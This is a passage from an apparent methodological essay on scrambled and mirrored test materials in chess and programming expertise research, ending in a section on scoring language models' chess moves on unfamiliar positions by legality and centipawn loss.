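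Researchers also dispute what counts as structure. Vicente answered his critics in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis* (2000). Gobet and Waters take up one argument from that exchange, that even truly random boards contain constraints of appearance that experts might exploit, because they use ordinary squares and pieces. Gobet and Waters reply that club players use the same boards and pieces as masters and should benefit just as much. Simon and Gobet object more generally that a theory loses its force if its defenders can find a new constraint after every unwelcome result. Scrambling controls carry the same risk, because a tester who decides which structure the scramble removed only after seeing the scores can explain away any outcome.

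### Levels at which structure can survive

The experiments on expert memory suggest at least five places to look before scoring a scrambled test:

- *Elements.* The pieces, words or symbols are still the familiar ones, and some people or programs may identify them faster than others.
- *Composition.* The mix of elements is still typical, as in ordinary random positions.
- *Small groups.* Some pairs and trios arise by chance. Others survive because the scramble moves them as a block, like the intact lines in a shuffled computer program.
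- *Overall arrangement.* Enough of the original may remain in place for a solver to recognise the whole.
- *Context.* What comes before or around the scrambled part may still be familiar.

Chase and Simon encountered the last of these in a less well-known experiment. They dictated sequences of moves at five seconds a move, some from master games and some made up of random legal moves. Skill made a large difference to memory even for the random sequences, where they had expected it to make none. Simon and Gobet point out that the players had first set up a position and studied it for 30 seconds. That position was full of familiar patterns, even though the moves that changed it were random.

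Shuffling can also leave familiar structure intact when that structure doesn't depend on what the tester shuffles. In a 1987 experiment by Coughlin and Patel, physicians and medical students recalled randomly ordered lists of symptoms. The physicians kept their advantage in recall in a case where the order of the symptoms had no medical meaning, but lost it in a case where it did.

Checking only the overall arrangement of a scrambled board can miss familiar patterns within it. Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues recently gave 51 amateur players the five-second test, using random boards generated by a computer script. Petrova (2026) reports in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* that eleven coaches confirmed these boards could never arise in a real game. The players therefore saw no familiar whole positions, but an impossible board can still have three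 pawns in front of a king in the usual way.

### Scrambling by degrees

A tester can learn more by scrambling the same material to several degrees. In the 1960s, Jongman and a colleague tried four degrees of randomness in chess. In 1986, Woodrow Barfield showed programmers intact code, code with its blocks in random order, and code with all its lines in random order. Vicente tested people's memory for the state of a simulated industrial plant when it was running normally, when it had a fault, and when its readings changed in physically meaningless ways. Accuracy fell from each condition to the next, and experts were more accurate than novices in all three.

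Comparing several degrees of scrambling gives information that a single scramble can't. In Gobet and Waters's experiment, the gain from 100 extra rating points fell by 24 percentage points when the first third of the pieces changed, by about 5 more when the second third changed, and by about 1 more when the last third changed. Most of the higher-rated players' advantage on game positions therefore depended on something that a fairly light scramble destroys.

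Large patterns fit this description. If 17 of 25 pieces stay where they are, a given pair remains complete 45% of the time, a chunk of five pieces 12% of the time and a template core of 13 pieces about once in 2,000 boards. If only 8 pieces stay, the pair survives 9% of the time and the five-piece chunk about once in 950 boards. CHREST does somewhat better than these figures imply, because it can recognise a chunk from a few of its pieces. In its simulations it still found some templates when one third of the pieces had changed, and hardly any on the more scrambled boards. (The players' early drop is probably steeper than their patterns alone would make it, since some of them were looking at only part of the board.)

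The curve is nearly flat after the early drop. More scrambling of the same kind would not remove the small lead the masters still have, because each new random board contains some patterns by chance. The tester has to estimate the size of that remaining lead.

### Reading a lead that remains

An advantage that survives scrambling can come entirely from memorized patterns, so it does not by itself show abstract competence. CHREST only recognizes stored patterns and fills in their slots, yet versions with more patterns recalled more of the truly random chess boards, and the effect was slightly larger than in human players.

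The masters' lead on scrambled boards may not come only from familiar patterns. Knowledge of how the squares relate to one another would also help on any board, and Gobet and Waters did not try to separate its effect from that of familiar small groups of pieces that occur by chance. Doing so would require boards that contain different numbers of these groups. The masters' lead should grow with the number of groups if the groups cause it, but stay about the same if it comes from knowledge of the board.

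This uncertainty matters little in chess. Grandmasters led the weakest group by 43.6 percentage points on game positions and by 6.0 on ordinary random ones, so shuffling the pieces removed about six sevenths of the lead. Even if the remaining 6.0 points came entirely from memorized patterns, one could still infer from this drop that grandmasters rely on such patterns. Other scrambles may leave much more familiar structure. A tester who assumed that shuffling five notes on a stave removes everything familiar would conclude that musicians have far better general memories than other people, when the musicians may only have recognised the remaining tunes.

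## Whether the task survives: rearranged and mirrored positions

Shuffling the pieces on a chess board removes most of what a master finds familiar, but it also changes the problem and can turn a winning position for White into a losing one. Checking the premise that scrambling preserves the task therefore takes more than comparing how the two versions look.

### A definition of the same task

In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) cite an example from the psychologist Max Wertheimer. Children who had seen how to find the area of a parallelogram had trouble using the method when the figure was upside down and tilted by 45 degrees. Flipping and turning a figure changes how it looks but not its area, so the task and its answer were the same.

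Flipping the figure is a task-preserving transformation, a change after which the correct answer is the same, or follows from the old answer by a known rule. In symbols, let A(x) be the correct answer to a problem x, and let T be a way of changing problems. T preserves the task if there is a known rule g such that

A(T(x)) = g(A(x)) for every problem x in the test.

For the parallelogram, g leaves the answer unchanged. If the task is multiplication and T doubles the first number, g doubles the answer, so 7 × 8 = 56 becomes 14 × 8 = 112. Testers of language models rely on the same principle when they rename the people in a puzzle. The tester must be able to state g without solving the new problems. Otherwise almost any change would pass, because the tester could solve the new problems one by one and call the list of answers a rule.

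The definition also depends on the task. In a recall experiment the correct answer is the board itself, so every rearrangement qualifies, and g rearranges the answer in the same way. Recalling Chase and Simon's random boards is therefore the same task as recalling their game positions. A test of how well someone chooses moves needs a change that preserves the task of finding the best move, and far fewer changes do that.

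### Shuffling, shifting and mirroring

Random placement does not preserve the task. Most shuffled boards are not legal chess positions. Pawns never stand on the first or last row, because they start on their side's second row, cannot move backwards, and turn into other pieces at the far end. If a shuffle scatters 12 pawns over the 64 squares, the chance that they all miss those two rows is about 2%. On about one board in ten, the two kings stand next to each other, which the rules also forbid. When a shuffled board is legal, its best move has no fixed relation to the old one, so there is no rule g.

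Sliding the whole position across the board can change the outcome, even though the pieces keep their places relative to one another. Linhares and Freitas, two critics of chunking theory, wrote in 2010 that experts regarded one such shifted position as "the very same position". Lane and Gobet (2011) showed in *Perception in Chess and Beyond* that moving the pieces down and to the left had left Black with no legal move, turning a position that White had been winning into a draw by stalemate.

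Their other example is the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. Black has a king on b8, a rook on c8 and pawns on a7 and b7. White has a knight on c7 and a queen on f4. The knight moves to a6, giving check from both knight and queen, and the king must go to the corner on a8. White then sacrifices the queen on b8, the rook has to take it, and the knight returns to c7 with checkmate. This works only because the edges of the board block the king's escape. Away from the corner the king can escape, and in the shifted version that Lane and Gobet print, Black is winning.

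Mirroring avoids this problem because the pieces keep their distances from the edges. Every piece moves the same way to the left as to the right, so a left-right reflection turns each legal move into another legal move, and g reflects the answer. If White's best move was knight f3 to g5, it is now knight c3 to b5. A top-to-bottom reflection also works if the pieces swap colours, since White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. The best move in this example then becomes Black's knight f6 to g4.

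Castling is the only rule that a left-right reflection affects. A king can castle only from its starting square on the e column, and the reflection puts an unmoved king on the d column. The task is therefore the same only if neither side could still castle. Gobet and Simon took their positions from about the twentieth move, when castling was rarely still possible.

### Saariluoma's rearranged boards

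Saariluoma tested whether chess patterns depend on where the pieces stand on the board. He divided game positions into quarters of 16 squares and swapped two of them, for example the top left and the bottom right. His players ranged from Class C to expert, and they saw each board for five seconds.

They recalled the unmoved quarters well, though not as well as ordinary game positions. They recalled the moved quarters even worse than random positions. Moving a quarter changed its place on the board and its relation to the other quarters, but kept its pieces in the same arrangement, with all the attacks and defences among them.

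Gobet and Simon suggest that players may have ignored the moved quarters, which are easy to spot because white pieces appear where black ones usually stand. That could explain why players recalled those quarters worse than random boards. But Saariluoma also moved all four quarters, which left no part of the board in its usual place for players to concentrate on. Recall was still close to the level for random positions.

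In other experiments, he built hybrid boards with quarters from four different games, each in its original corner. White's pieces stayed mostly on White's side and Black's on Black's, and Gobet and Simon note that the pawns still formed a plausible structure. Some boards were illegal, for example when the four quarters contained two white kings or none. Players still recalled them about as well as real positions.

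A castled king and its pawns fit inside one quarter, so chunking theory easily explains the result. The result is harder to explain with Holding's SEEK theory, which relies on prototypes of whole positions. Templates whose cores span several quarters should not have helped with these boards either.

The hybrids also show that a scramble can change the task completely without removing much familiar structure. A player who knew the best moves in the four original games still wouldn't know the best move on the hybrid, so hybrids fail the definition just as random boards do, but recall hardly dropped. Testers therefore have to check directly whether a scramble preserves the task, because scores can stay about the same even when the task has changed.

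### The mirror experiment

Saariluoma did not test boards on which the pieces change location but the whole arrangement stays intact. Gobet and Simon did, with 5 masters, 11 experts and 9 Class A players. They took positions with about 25 pieces from obscure master games and showed each one on a computer screen for five seconds. Each player saw four or five positions in each of four versions: unchanged, reflected top to bottom with the colours swapped, reflected left to right, and reflected both ways. When Gobet and Simon questioned the players afterwards, none seemed to have noticed how the boards had been changed.

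Swapping the colours made no reliable difference, so the table combines the versions in pairs. It shows the percentage of pieces that players recalled correctly.

| Group | Unchanged or colour-swapped | Reflected left to right, with or without colour swap | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 | 14.4 | 19% |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 | 11.1 | 22% |
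| Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 20% |

Mirroring the positions lowered the players' recall by 10.3 points on average. Recall fell much more on random boards, where every group recalled about 13 or 14% of the pieces, judging by the error counts. The drop from mirroring was about a quarter of the drop on random boards for the masters, and about a third for the other players.

The masters lost twice as many points as the Class A players, which looks like a skill-by-structure interaction and was statistically significant, but all three groups lost about a fifth of their score. The difference in points could therefore arise because mirrored boards are harder for everyone in the same proportion. In Chase and Simon's experiment, by contrast, the master lost more than the beginner both in absolute terms and as a proportion of the score. The mirrored-board experiment shows that players at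 all three levels benefit from seeing pieces where they usually stand, but it does not establish that masters depend on this more than weaker players do.

A left-right reflection probably matters more than a colour swap because of where the kings usually stand. In a database of 10,500 games, Gobet and Simon found that after 20 moves, 82% of White's kings and 85% of Black's were on the right-hand side of the board, as White sees it. Only about 8% were on the three leftmost columns. A colour swap exchanges a white king on g1 for a black king on g8, and both are common, whereas a left-right reflection usually moves both kings to a side where players seldom see them.

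### The same test on a program

Before testing people, Gobet and Simon ran the experiment on a simplified version of CHREST in which every stored pattern included the exact squares of its pieces. They trained it on several thousand grandmaster positions, pausing at 14 stages as its net grew to 70,000 nodes to test it on 50 new positions in all four versions.

Averaged over the 14 stages, the program recalled 65.4% of the pieces on unchanged boards, 63.2% on colour-swapped boards, 53.3% on boards reflected left to right and 52.5% on boards reflected both ways. Its recall averaged 11.4 percentage points lower on the last two versions than on the first two, close to the players' drop of 10.3 points.

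These two averages are close partly by luck. The program's average depends on the stages at which Gobet and Simon tested it, and the players' average depends on how many masters and Class A players took part. The scoring also favoured the program, which received credit for every correct piece in any chunk it recognised and no penalty for errors. The pattern across the four versions is better evidence. For both the program and the players, a colour swap lowered the score little or not at all, a left-right reflection lowered it by about a fifth, and doing both lowered it no more than the reflection alone.

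The program predicted the effect of skill less well. Its loss from mirroring stopped growing once it had about 2,500 nodes, but the masters lost more points than the experts. There were only five masters, so this difference may be due to chance.

The players' errors also suggest that they failed to recognise some patterns on mirrored boards. Masters left out an average of 2.0 pieces on unchanged boards and 6.0 on boards reflected left to right, though only 3.0 on boards reflected both ways. Experts left out 4.3, 7.6 and 7.7 pieces, respectively. The number of pieces placed on wrong squares did not change reliably, whereas it would have risen if players had recognised a pattern but forgotten which side of the board it was on.

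### Location or direction?

With Saariluoma's results, the mirror experiment completes a two-by-two comparison.

| | Overall structure kept | Overall structure changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Location kept** | Unchanged position: normal recall | Hybrid of four games: close to normal |
| **Location changed** | Left-right mirror image: about a fifth lower | Quarters swapped: close to random |

The top row suggests that overall structure adds little to recall when pieces are in their usual places. The bottom row is harder to interpret because the two boards differ in more than their overall structure. Swapping quarters often puts white pieces deep in Black's half, while a left-right reflection keeps every piece on the same row of the board.

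A reflection also reverses direction, so a bishop that attacked a knight from the left now attacks it from the right. Gobet and Simon regret that no transformation changes the location of the pieces while keeping both their relations and the direction of those relations. This matters because a player could store patterns that specify left and right but no particular squares. Such patterns would not match a left-right mirror image, but they would still match after a colour swap, since each side's pieces face the enemy in the same way. The players' scores fit this explanation as well as they fit patterns tied to exact squares.

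Saariluoma's swapped quarters are the best evidence that players' patterns are tied to exact squares, because moving a quarter of the board reverses nothing inside it. Waters and Gobet provide more evidence in *Mental Imagery and Chunks*. They showed 36 players boards with every piece moved diagonally by half a square, onto the corner where four squares meet. The pieces kept their arrangement and directions, but recall was much worse than on normal boards. Waters and Gobet think that players had to mentally move the pieces back one at a time, at about an eighth of a second each, before they could recognise a chunk. Bishops were easier to recall than knights, perhaps because bishops move diagonally, as the shift did. The strange display may have made the boards harder to read for other reasons too, but players should not have needed to move the pieces back if their patterns consisted only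 of relations between pieces.

### How many chunks a master needs

The argument about location began with Holding's claim that a master needs only about 2,500 chunks, far fewer than the usual estimate of 50,000. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 has the same shape as a black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and each has a mirror image on the queenside. If a player stores the relations between the pieces and ignores colour and location, one chunk can represent all four patterns. Holding expected a further reduction from treating a pattern as the same chunk when it is shifted across the board.

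The two estimates imply different kinds of expertise. Someone with 2,500 patterns that work anywhere has learned something close to general rules, with variables for colour and place, while someone with 50,000 patterns tied to fixed squares has memorized far more and generalized less.

Gobet and Simon rejected Holding's figure. They point out that merging the two colours would not lower the original estimate, because the program behind it already stored identical white and black patterns as one chunk. They argue that the mirror experiment rules out merging patterns across locations, since players with location-free chunks should have recalled all four versions equally well. They add that location changes what a pattern means in play. On an otherwise empty board, a white bishop on e3 with a pawn on d2 controls nine squares. If both pieces move three columns to the right and four rows up, the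 bishop controls only one.

Their evidence on location is fairly strong when combined with Saariluoma's. They also conclude that chunks encode colour, but the players recalled colour-swapped boards about as well as unchanged ones, and only the program showed a reliable difference. The experiment removes one argument for a number lower than 50,000, but it doesn't confirm that figure, which is still an extrapolation from an early program.

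### Attack and defence

Later critics argued that experts store the relations between pieces. McGregor and Howes (2002) studied attack and defence relations in *The role of attack and defence semantics in skilled players' memory*. Bilalić and colleagues (2010) cite them, along with Chase and Simon and Gobet and Simon, for the view that expert knowledge includes both the typical locations of objects and the relations between them.

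Linhares and Freitas went further and proposed replacing pattern recognition with "experience recognition". In their view, experts use analogy to see that two positions are alike, even if the boards look different. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) describe the debate in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*. Linhares and Brum had found that stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract relations. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players did this because their instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum replied that experts could encode positions at that level but novices could not.

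The instructions may explain why experts used abstract relations in that task, so the result doesn't show that they use them in a five-second recall test. But experts evidently had an ability to use these relations that novices lacked, and instructions alone can't give a player that ability.

Evidence from recall experiments is mixed. Linhares and Freitas observed that in Chase and Simon's data, the relations between pieces within a chunk were much the same for players of different strength, and Lane and Gobet agreed. Linhares and colleagues let players see and rebuild each position twice, and found that weak and strong players made different errors, especially in the attacks they missed. Gong and colleagues found that higher-rated players encoded more abstract and meaningful chess relations.

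In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang tested 79 players on the chess knowledge they could state in words and on their memory for positions. The two scores correlated at .67, and knowledge still explained 16% of the differences in memory after Lane and Chang controlled for how much the players had played and studied. They conclude that both concepts and familiar patterns contribute to recall. However, the knowledge score could also reflect how much a player has learned from the same hours of practice, including patterns that no questionnaire would detect.

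### Reading a partial fall

If players relied only on relations that ignore location and direction, they would recall mirrored positions as well as the originals. If they relied only on patterns tied to exact squares, and a mirrored board contained no such patterns, they would recall it no better than a random board. Their actual recall falls between these two levels. The drop from the original positions is evidence that some patterns are tied to a place or a direction, while the remaining advantage over random boards may come from more general knowledge.

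It does not prove that players used such knowledge, however. The program had only patterns tied to exact squares, and it still recalled more than half the pieces on mirrored boards. Some of its patterns fit those boards because kings occasionally castle on the other side. The case for relational knowledge depends on other evidence, such as the experiments on grouping positions and the concepts players use. One such concept is the fork, an attack by one piece on two others at once, which players recognise anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon themselves write that masters "surely possess some generalized chunks".

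Lane and Gobet suggest that players use both specific and general chunks, and that specific chunks are faster because a general one has variables to fill in before it can be used. If so, a five-second viewing time would favour specific chunks, and the loss from mirroring should shrink when players have longer to look. They also accept that tying every pattern to exact squares is too restrictive for small exchanges. Someone who learns that a white pawn on d4 can take a black knight on e5 should also know that a pawn on e4 can take a knight on f5, but CHREST's way of storing locations prevents this inference.

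Recall tests such generalisation only indirectly. A mirrored board can also test it through moves, because the reflected answer is certain to be correct. Lane and Gobet cite a 1999 study by Didierjean, Cauzinille-Marmèche and Savina of how novices learn chess from examples. The novices could not transfer the smothered mate to its mirror image, although the winning moves were the same apart from left and right. That suggests they had learned it as a pattern for one side of the board. Masters, who have seen the smothered mate in many games, might well do better, either because they understand why it works or because they have memorized it on both sides.

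## Recall and skill are different measures

Most of the chess experiments described so far tested how well players remember a board, but chess skill means choosing good moves. The measurement premise is that a score reflects the competence in question. If scrambling affects recall and move choice differently, a tester who measures only recall can reach the wrong conclusion about skill.

### Equal recall, better moves

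In 1982, Dennis Holding and R. I. Reynolds tested chess players in six skill categories, from novice to expert, on semi-random positions, in which the pieces are only partly scrambled. The players saw each position for a few seconds and tried to recall it, and they also looked for the best move. According to Gobet and Simon's summary, recall was unrelated to skill, but stronger players searched for the best move more effectively.

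With the same boards and the same players, the experts' advantage disappeared in recall but survived in the moves they chose. A tester who measured only recall would have concluded that the advantage came from memorized patterns, while one who measured only the moves would have credited the experts with abstract competence.

Holding saw the result as evidence against chunking theory. According to that theory, better players choose better moves because they recognise more patterns on the board, which also improves their recall. Players with equal recall should therefore choose equally good moves, but they didn't. Holding attributed the better moves to the ability to search ahead and evaluate the resulting positions, rather than to recognition.

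Gobet and Simon reply that a master also recognises patterns in the positions he imagines during a search, which a memory test on the starting position doesn't measure.

Suppose a scrambled board has a white knight on b5, a black queen on a8 and a black king on e8. The three pieces form no familiar group, and none attacks another. But if the knight moves to c7, it attacks the king and queen at once, and White wins the queen unless Black can capture the knight. A strong player may recognise this fork as soon as he imagines the move, but he gets no credit for it in a recall test, which scores only whether he puts the pieces back on their squares.

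Holding's argument also depends on the players' recall actually being equal, but a small experiment can easily miss the slight recall advantage that stronger players keep on scrambled boards. Recognizing one extra pattern may add only two or three pieces to a player's recall and still lead the player to the winning move.

The reply makes chunking theory compatible with the result, but it does not show that recognition produced the better moves. After two or three imagined moves, most of the pieces are still on their scrambled squares, so large familiar patterns should seldom appear. The stronger players must have relied mainly on calculation or on small patterns such as the fork. Either would be closer to abstract competence than memorizing arrangements of pieces on fixed squares. The recall test did not detect either one.

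### Cutting the time to search

Scrambling makes recognition harder but leaves a player free to search. Researchers have also used short time limits, which restrict search but still allow recognition. If strong players still play well at speed, recognition probably accounts for much of their skill.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon analysed matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, faced four to eight members of a national team at once. He had far less time per move than his opponents, yet he played only slightly below his tournament strength. In 1988, Calderwood and colleagues also found that play was only slightly worse in fast games than in normal ones.

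Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed both results in 2003. They objected that Calderwood and colleagues had relied on scores from two grandmasters, which did not distinguish masters from much weaker Class B players even in normal games. A measure that misses such a large difference in skill is unlikely to detect the effect of a time limit. Chabris and Hearst added that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied.

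Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find blunders by top grandmasters at six of the annual tournaments in Monaco, where the players met in rapid games and in blindfold games, which they played without seeing the position. The comparison was with normal, or classical, games between the same players. A blunder was generally a move that the program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than its own choice. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), gives their figures:

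| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Players made significantly fewer blunders in classical games than in rapid or blindfold games, which did not differ reliably from each other. The pattern was the same when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger errors. They concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed, that search and pattern recognition are both important, and that the argument over which dominates was "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless".

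Gobet agrees that players combine the two but interprets the numbers differently. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time and made 36.5% more blunders, which is fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. He argues that if skill depended mainly on search, such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders than that.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions a player must examine grows exponentially with depth. Someone who considers three moves at every turn examines about 3ⁿ positions to look n turns ahead. Cutting that number to a sixth shortens the search by only log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6 turns, so even a player who relied entirely on search might still avoid most gross blunders in a rapid game.

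The blunder count is also a crude measure of skill. Gobet notes that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders in the sample. He adds that nobody can say whether the increase is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. The size of the drop in recall on Chase and Simon's random boards is likewise hard to interpret without comparing players of different skill.

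Gobet's program SEARCH combines recognition and search, and also models how imagined positions fade. In a version with 150,000 chunks, roughly grandmaster level, 62% of the moves it considers while looking ahead come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These figures are predictions, not observations of players. Better evidence comes from Saariluoma, who found in 1990 that players tend to choose a longer, stereotyped route to checkmate even when a shorter but unusual one exists. That result shows directly, without inference from recall, that familiar patterns influence the moves players choose.

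### Which part of recall goes with playing strength

Recall of boards from real games rises with skill, but that does not show which aspect of recall is related to playing strength. Gong and colleagues tested 25 rated players, from near-beginners to one level below master, and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Everyone saw each board for five seconds and tried to rebuild it, then repeated this several times. The researchers counted a group of pieces as a chunk if someone placed them one after another on both of the first two attempts.

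The table shows their results for game positions. The two correlation columns cover only rated players, and the correlations with rating take account of age.

| Measure | Players' average | Non-players' average | Correlation with recall | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of largest chunk | 4.56 | 2.60 | .38 | .60 |
| Number of chunks | 2.74 | 1.02 | .70 | .29 |
| Attack and defence relations within chunks | 0.47 | 0.23 | .25 | .20 |

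The number of chunks best predicted how much a player remembered, but only the size of the largest chunk reliably predicted how well the player played. Attack and defence relations distinguished players from non-players, but not strong players from weak ones. On random boards, neither the size nor the number of chunks was significantly related to rating.

Even the size of the largest chunk explained only 22% of the variation in rating when Gong and colleagues used it as the sole predictor. Their sample of 25 players included no masters, and each correlation rests on two boards per player. With so few players, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, so the other measures may be more closely related to skill than these results suggest.

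Gong and colleagues doubt that a memory test is the best way to find out what makes a chess player strong. They suggest asking players to choose a move first and testing their memory afterwards, as de Groot did in some of his original studies. A researcher could then check whether the pieces a player remembers are the ones that matter for the chosen move. A player who expects a memory test may focus on different pieces.

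### Slower but just as accurate

Speed and accuracy can also lead to different conclusions on a single task. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, asked 18 experts and 24 unrated club players to search six miniature boards of 16 squares each. Each board had a king in one corner and two pieces that might be attacking it. The player had to find the one board where both pieces attacked the king as quickly as possible. An eye tracker kept the other five boards blank while the player looked at one.

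The boards showed the usual chess symbols in half the trials and letters, such as B for bishop, in the other half. Changing the symbols to letters is a task-preserving transformation because it removes only the familiar look of the pieces, leaving every attack and the correct board the same.

| Group | Time with symbols | Time with letters | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.63 s | 4.75 s | 1.1 s (31%) |
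| Novices | 4.93 s | 5.54 s | 0.6 s (12%) |

The experts slowed down more than the novices, both in seconds and as a proportion of their time, and their lead shrank from 1.3 seconds to 0.8. Measured by speed, this is a clear skill-by-structure interaction, and it suggests that experts store patterns partly in terms of how the pieces look. The experts' first looks at each board support this, since the advantage appeared in both short and long looks with symbols but only in long looks with letters.

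Accuracy alone would not have shown that familiar symbols helped the experts. Both groups chose the wrong board in only 0.5% to 0.8% of trials, whichever notation they saw. The players could still apply their knowledge of how the pieces attack to letters, though it took them longer.

The task was so easy that accuracy didn't distinguish experts from novices even with normal symbols, so accuracy could hardly have revealed an interaction. The players also had as long as they needed. A four-second deadline would probably have made many of the slow answers wrong or missing, and the same loss of speed would then have looked like a loss of competence.

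Studies of random boards have found a similar split. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) measured how much of a board players take in at a glance. Experts took in far more than weaker players on structured positions but no more on random ones. But when Bilalić and colleagues had players search for particular pieces, experts kept an advantage on random boards because they were better at recognising individual pieces. Random placement breaks up the groups of pieces that help players take in a large area at once, but the pieces themselves remain just as familiar.

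### Programmers and shuffled code

The choice of measure also matters in research on programmers, not just in chess. Programmers' experience had been linked to how quickly they could get a program running, but not to how quickly they could debug, modify or understand a new one. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, looked instead for differences between skill levels in how programmers organise what they know.

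McKeithen and colleagues began with a version of the chess experiment. The participants were 24 beginners taking their first course in the programming language ALGOL W, 23 people who had just finished that course, and 6 experts who taught it. Half of each group saw a working program of 31 lines, and the other half saw the same lines in random order. Participants studied the lines for two minutes, spent three minutes writing down what they remembered, and did this five times. The researchers counted the lines that each person reproduced word for word and in the right relative order.

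Experts remembered more of the working program than beginners did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the shuffled one. By the fifth attempt, all three experts who saw the working program could reproduce a line that opened a standard loop for reading in data, and none of the beginners could. The result on the shuffled program is less certain because only three experts saw it. These experts also remembered several familiar parts of loops, which suggests that shuffling left some structure intact within the lines.

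In chess, most of the experts' advantage in recall appears after the first look. Here the advantage grew with each attempt, so its measured size can depend on the number of attempts.

A second experiment completely separated knowledge from the amount remembered. McKeithen and colleagues gave 22 programmers a shuffled deck of 21 ALGOL W keywords, such as IF, WHILE and TRUE. The programmers studied the words until they could recite them all, then recited the full set 25 times. Since everyone had to remember every word, accuracy scores would not have distinguished beginners from experts.

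The order in which they recited the words did differ with skill. Some beginners grouped words by their first letter or strung them into phrases of ordinary English, one of which began "true is real then false". Intermediate programmers mixed such phrases with groupings from programming, such as IF, THEN and ELSE. The experts' groupings were based on programming and were very similar to one another.

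Recall of a shuffled program is a poor measure of programming ability, because a shuffled program usually doesn't run and so gives a programmer nothing to understand or repair. A better control would remove familiar structure but leave a working program. Soloway and Ehrlich did this in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) by breaking programmers' conventions. They proposed that experts know many "plans", stock fragments of code for common jobs such as keeping a running total, and unwritten rules for combining them into programs.

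Suppose a program adds up prices but stores the total in a variable called "Count". The name doesn't affect how the program runs, and anyone who reads every line can work out what it does. An experienced reader may still assume that the program counts items, because programmers normally use that name for a counter.

Soloway and Ehrlich found that such unconventional programs disrupted experienced programmers' understanding, as Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) also report. This is stronger evidence about programming than the shuffled-line result, because understanding code is part of a programmer's work. It shows that experts rely on conventions when they read a program, but they may still be able to manage without them, since a programmer who notices the odd naming can slow down and follow the code line by line.

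Experts do not always lose their recall advantage when material is scrambled. They have kept it in memory for musical pitch and for dance steps. A recall result from one field is therefore a poor guide to recall in another, and an even worse guide to results on a different measure.

### What to score

A tester can avoid much of this confusion by scoring speed, accuracy, rule-following and quality of choice separately.

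Speed shows whether a solver has lost a shortcut. Reingold and Sheridan's experts needed almost a third more time with letters but still found the right board. Under a tight deadline, slow solvers fail, so the test no longer separates recall from skill. Without a deadline, the tester must record the time to detect the loss of the shortcut.

Accuracy works well for tasks with one correct answer, as long as the original version is not so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that everyone fails. Many chess positions have several good moves, so a tester who accepts only the best one scores a move that is almost as good the same as one that loses the queen.

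The quality of a move is a matter of degree. In *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) had 30 players choose moves, some in ordinary positions and others in random ones, and used the chess program Stockfish to value the best moves in hundredths of a pawn. A program can value a move on any board where the rules still apply, so a tester doesn't need a known solution. A finer scale also lets the tester detect errors too small to meet Chabris and Hearst's threshold of one and a half pawns.

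Barr's main finding is that stronger players remembered less about how they had chosen their moves, as one would expect if much of their thinking had become automatic. This is another reason not to treat memory as a stand-in for skill, even though stronger players remember more of a board from a real game.

Rule-following needs its own score, separate from move quality, because a player can obey every rule and still play badly. A chess beginner who knows how the pieces move can find a legal move on a scrambled board as reliably as a master, though usually a much worse one, so the two score the same if a tester counts only legal moves. If the tester instead scores both illegal and bad moves as zero, the results can't distinguish a player who has forgotten how the knight moves from one who knows the rules but overlooked a threat.

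## Chess-playing models on unfamiliar positions

A tester can ask a language model for a move on any chess board, including one that no real game would produce, and score the move's legality separately from its quality. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with 1,500 positions at three levels of familiarity. They concluded that language models play well when they can draw on remembered patterns but otherwise don't reliably apply even the rules of chess. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the unfamiliar positions were also harder in ways that have little to do with memory.

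### Three sets of positions

Outsiders don't know which chess positions a commercial model met in training, so Pleiss and colleagues used a public database as a stand-in. It holds more than 2.7 million games by players rated 2,200 or higher, and a position that is common there is probably common in training data too. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- *Openings.* A program worked outwards from the starting position and kept every position that occurs at least 1,000 times in the database. It stopped at 500, so most of these positions are only a few moves into a game.
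- *Random play.* Each side made ten random legal moves from the starting position. The program discarded any result that was in the database.
- *Random placement.* The program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It rejected boards with pawns on impossible squares, boards where the game was already over, and boards where the side that had just moved was in check.

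Every board in the random-placement set passes a basic legality check and has at least one legal move, unlike many of Chase and Simon's random boards. But the three sets are separate samples, and no randomly placed board is a scrambled version of a particular opening, so there are no matched pairs of problems to compare.

### Centipawn loss and illegal moves

Each model received a position as a line of text and returned one recommended move with a short justification. The chess program Stockfish valued the position before and after the move, from the point of view of the player making it. Centipawn loss is the difference in hundredths of a pawn:

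loss = value before the move − value after the move,

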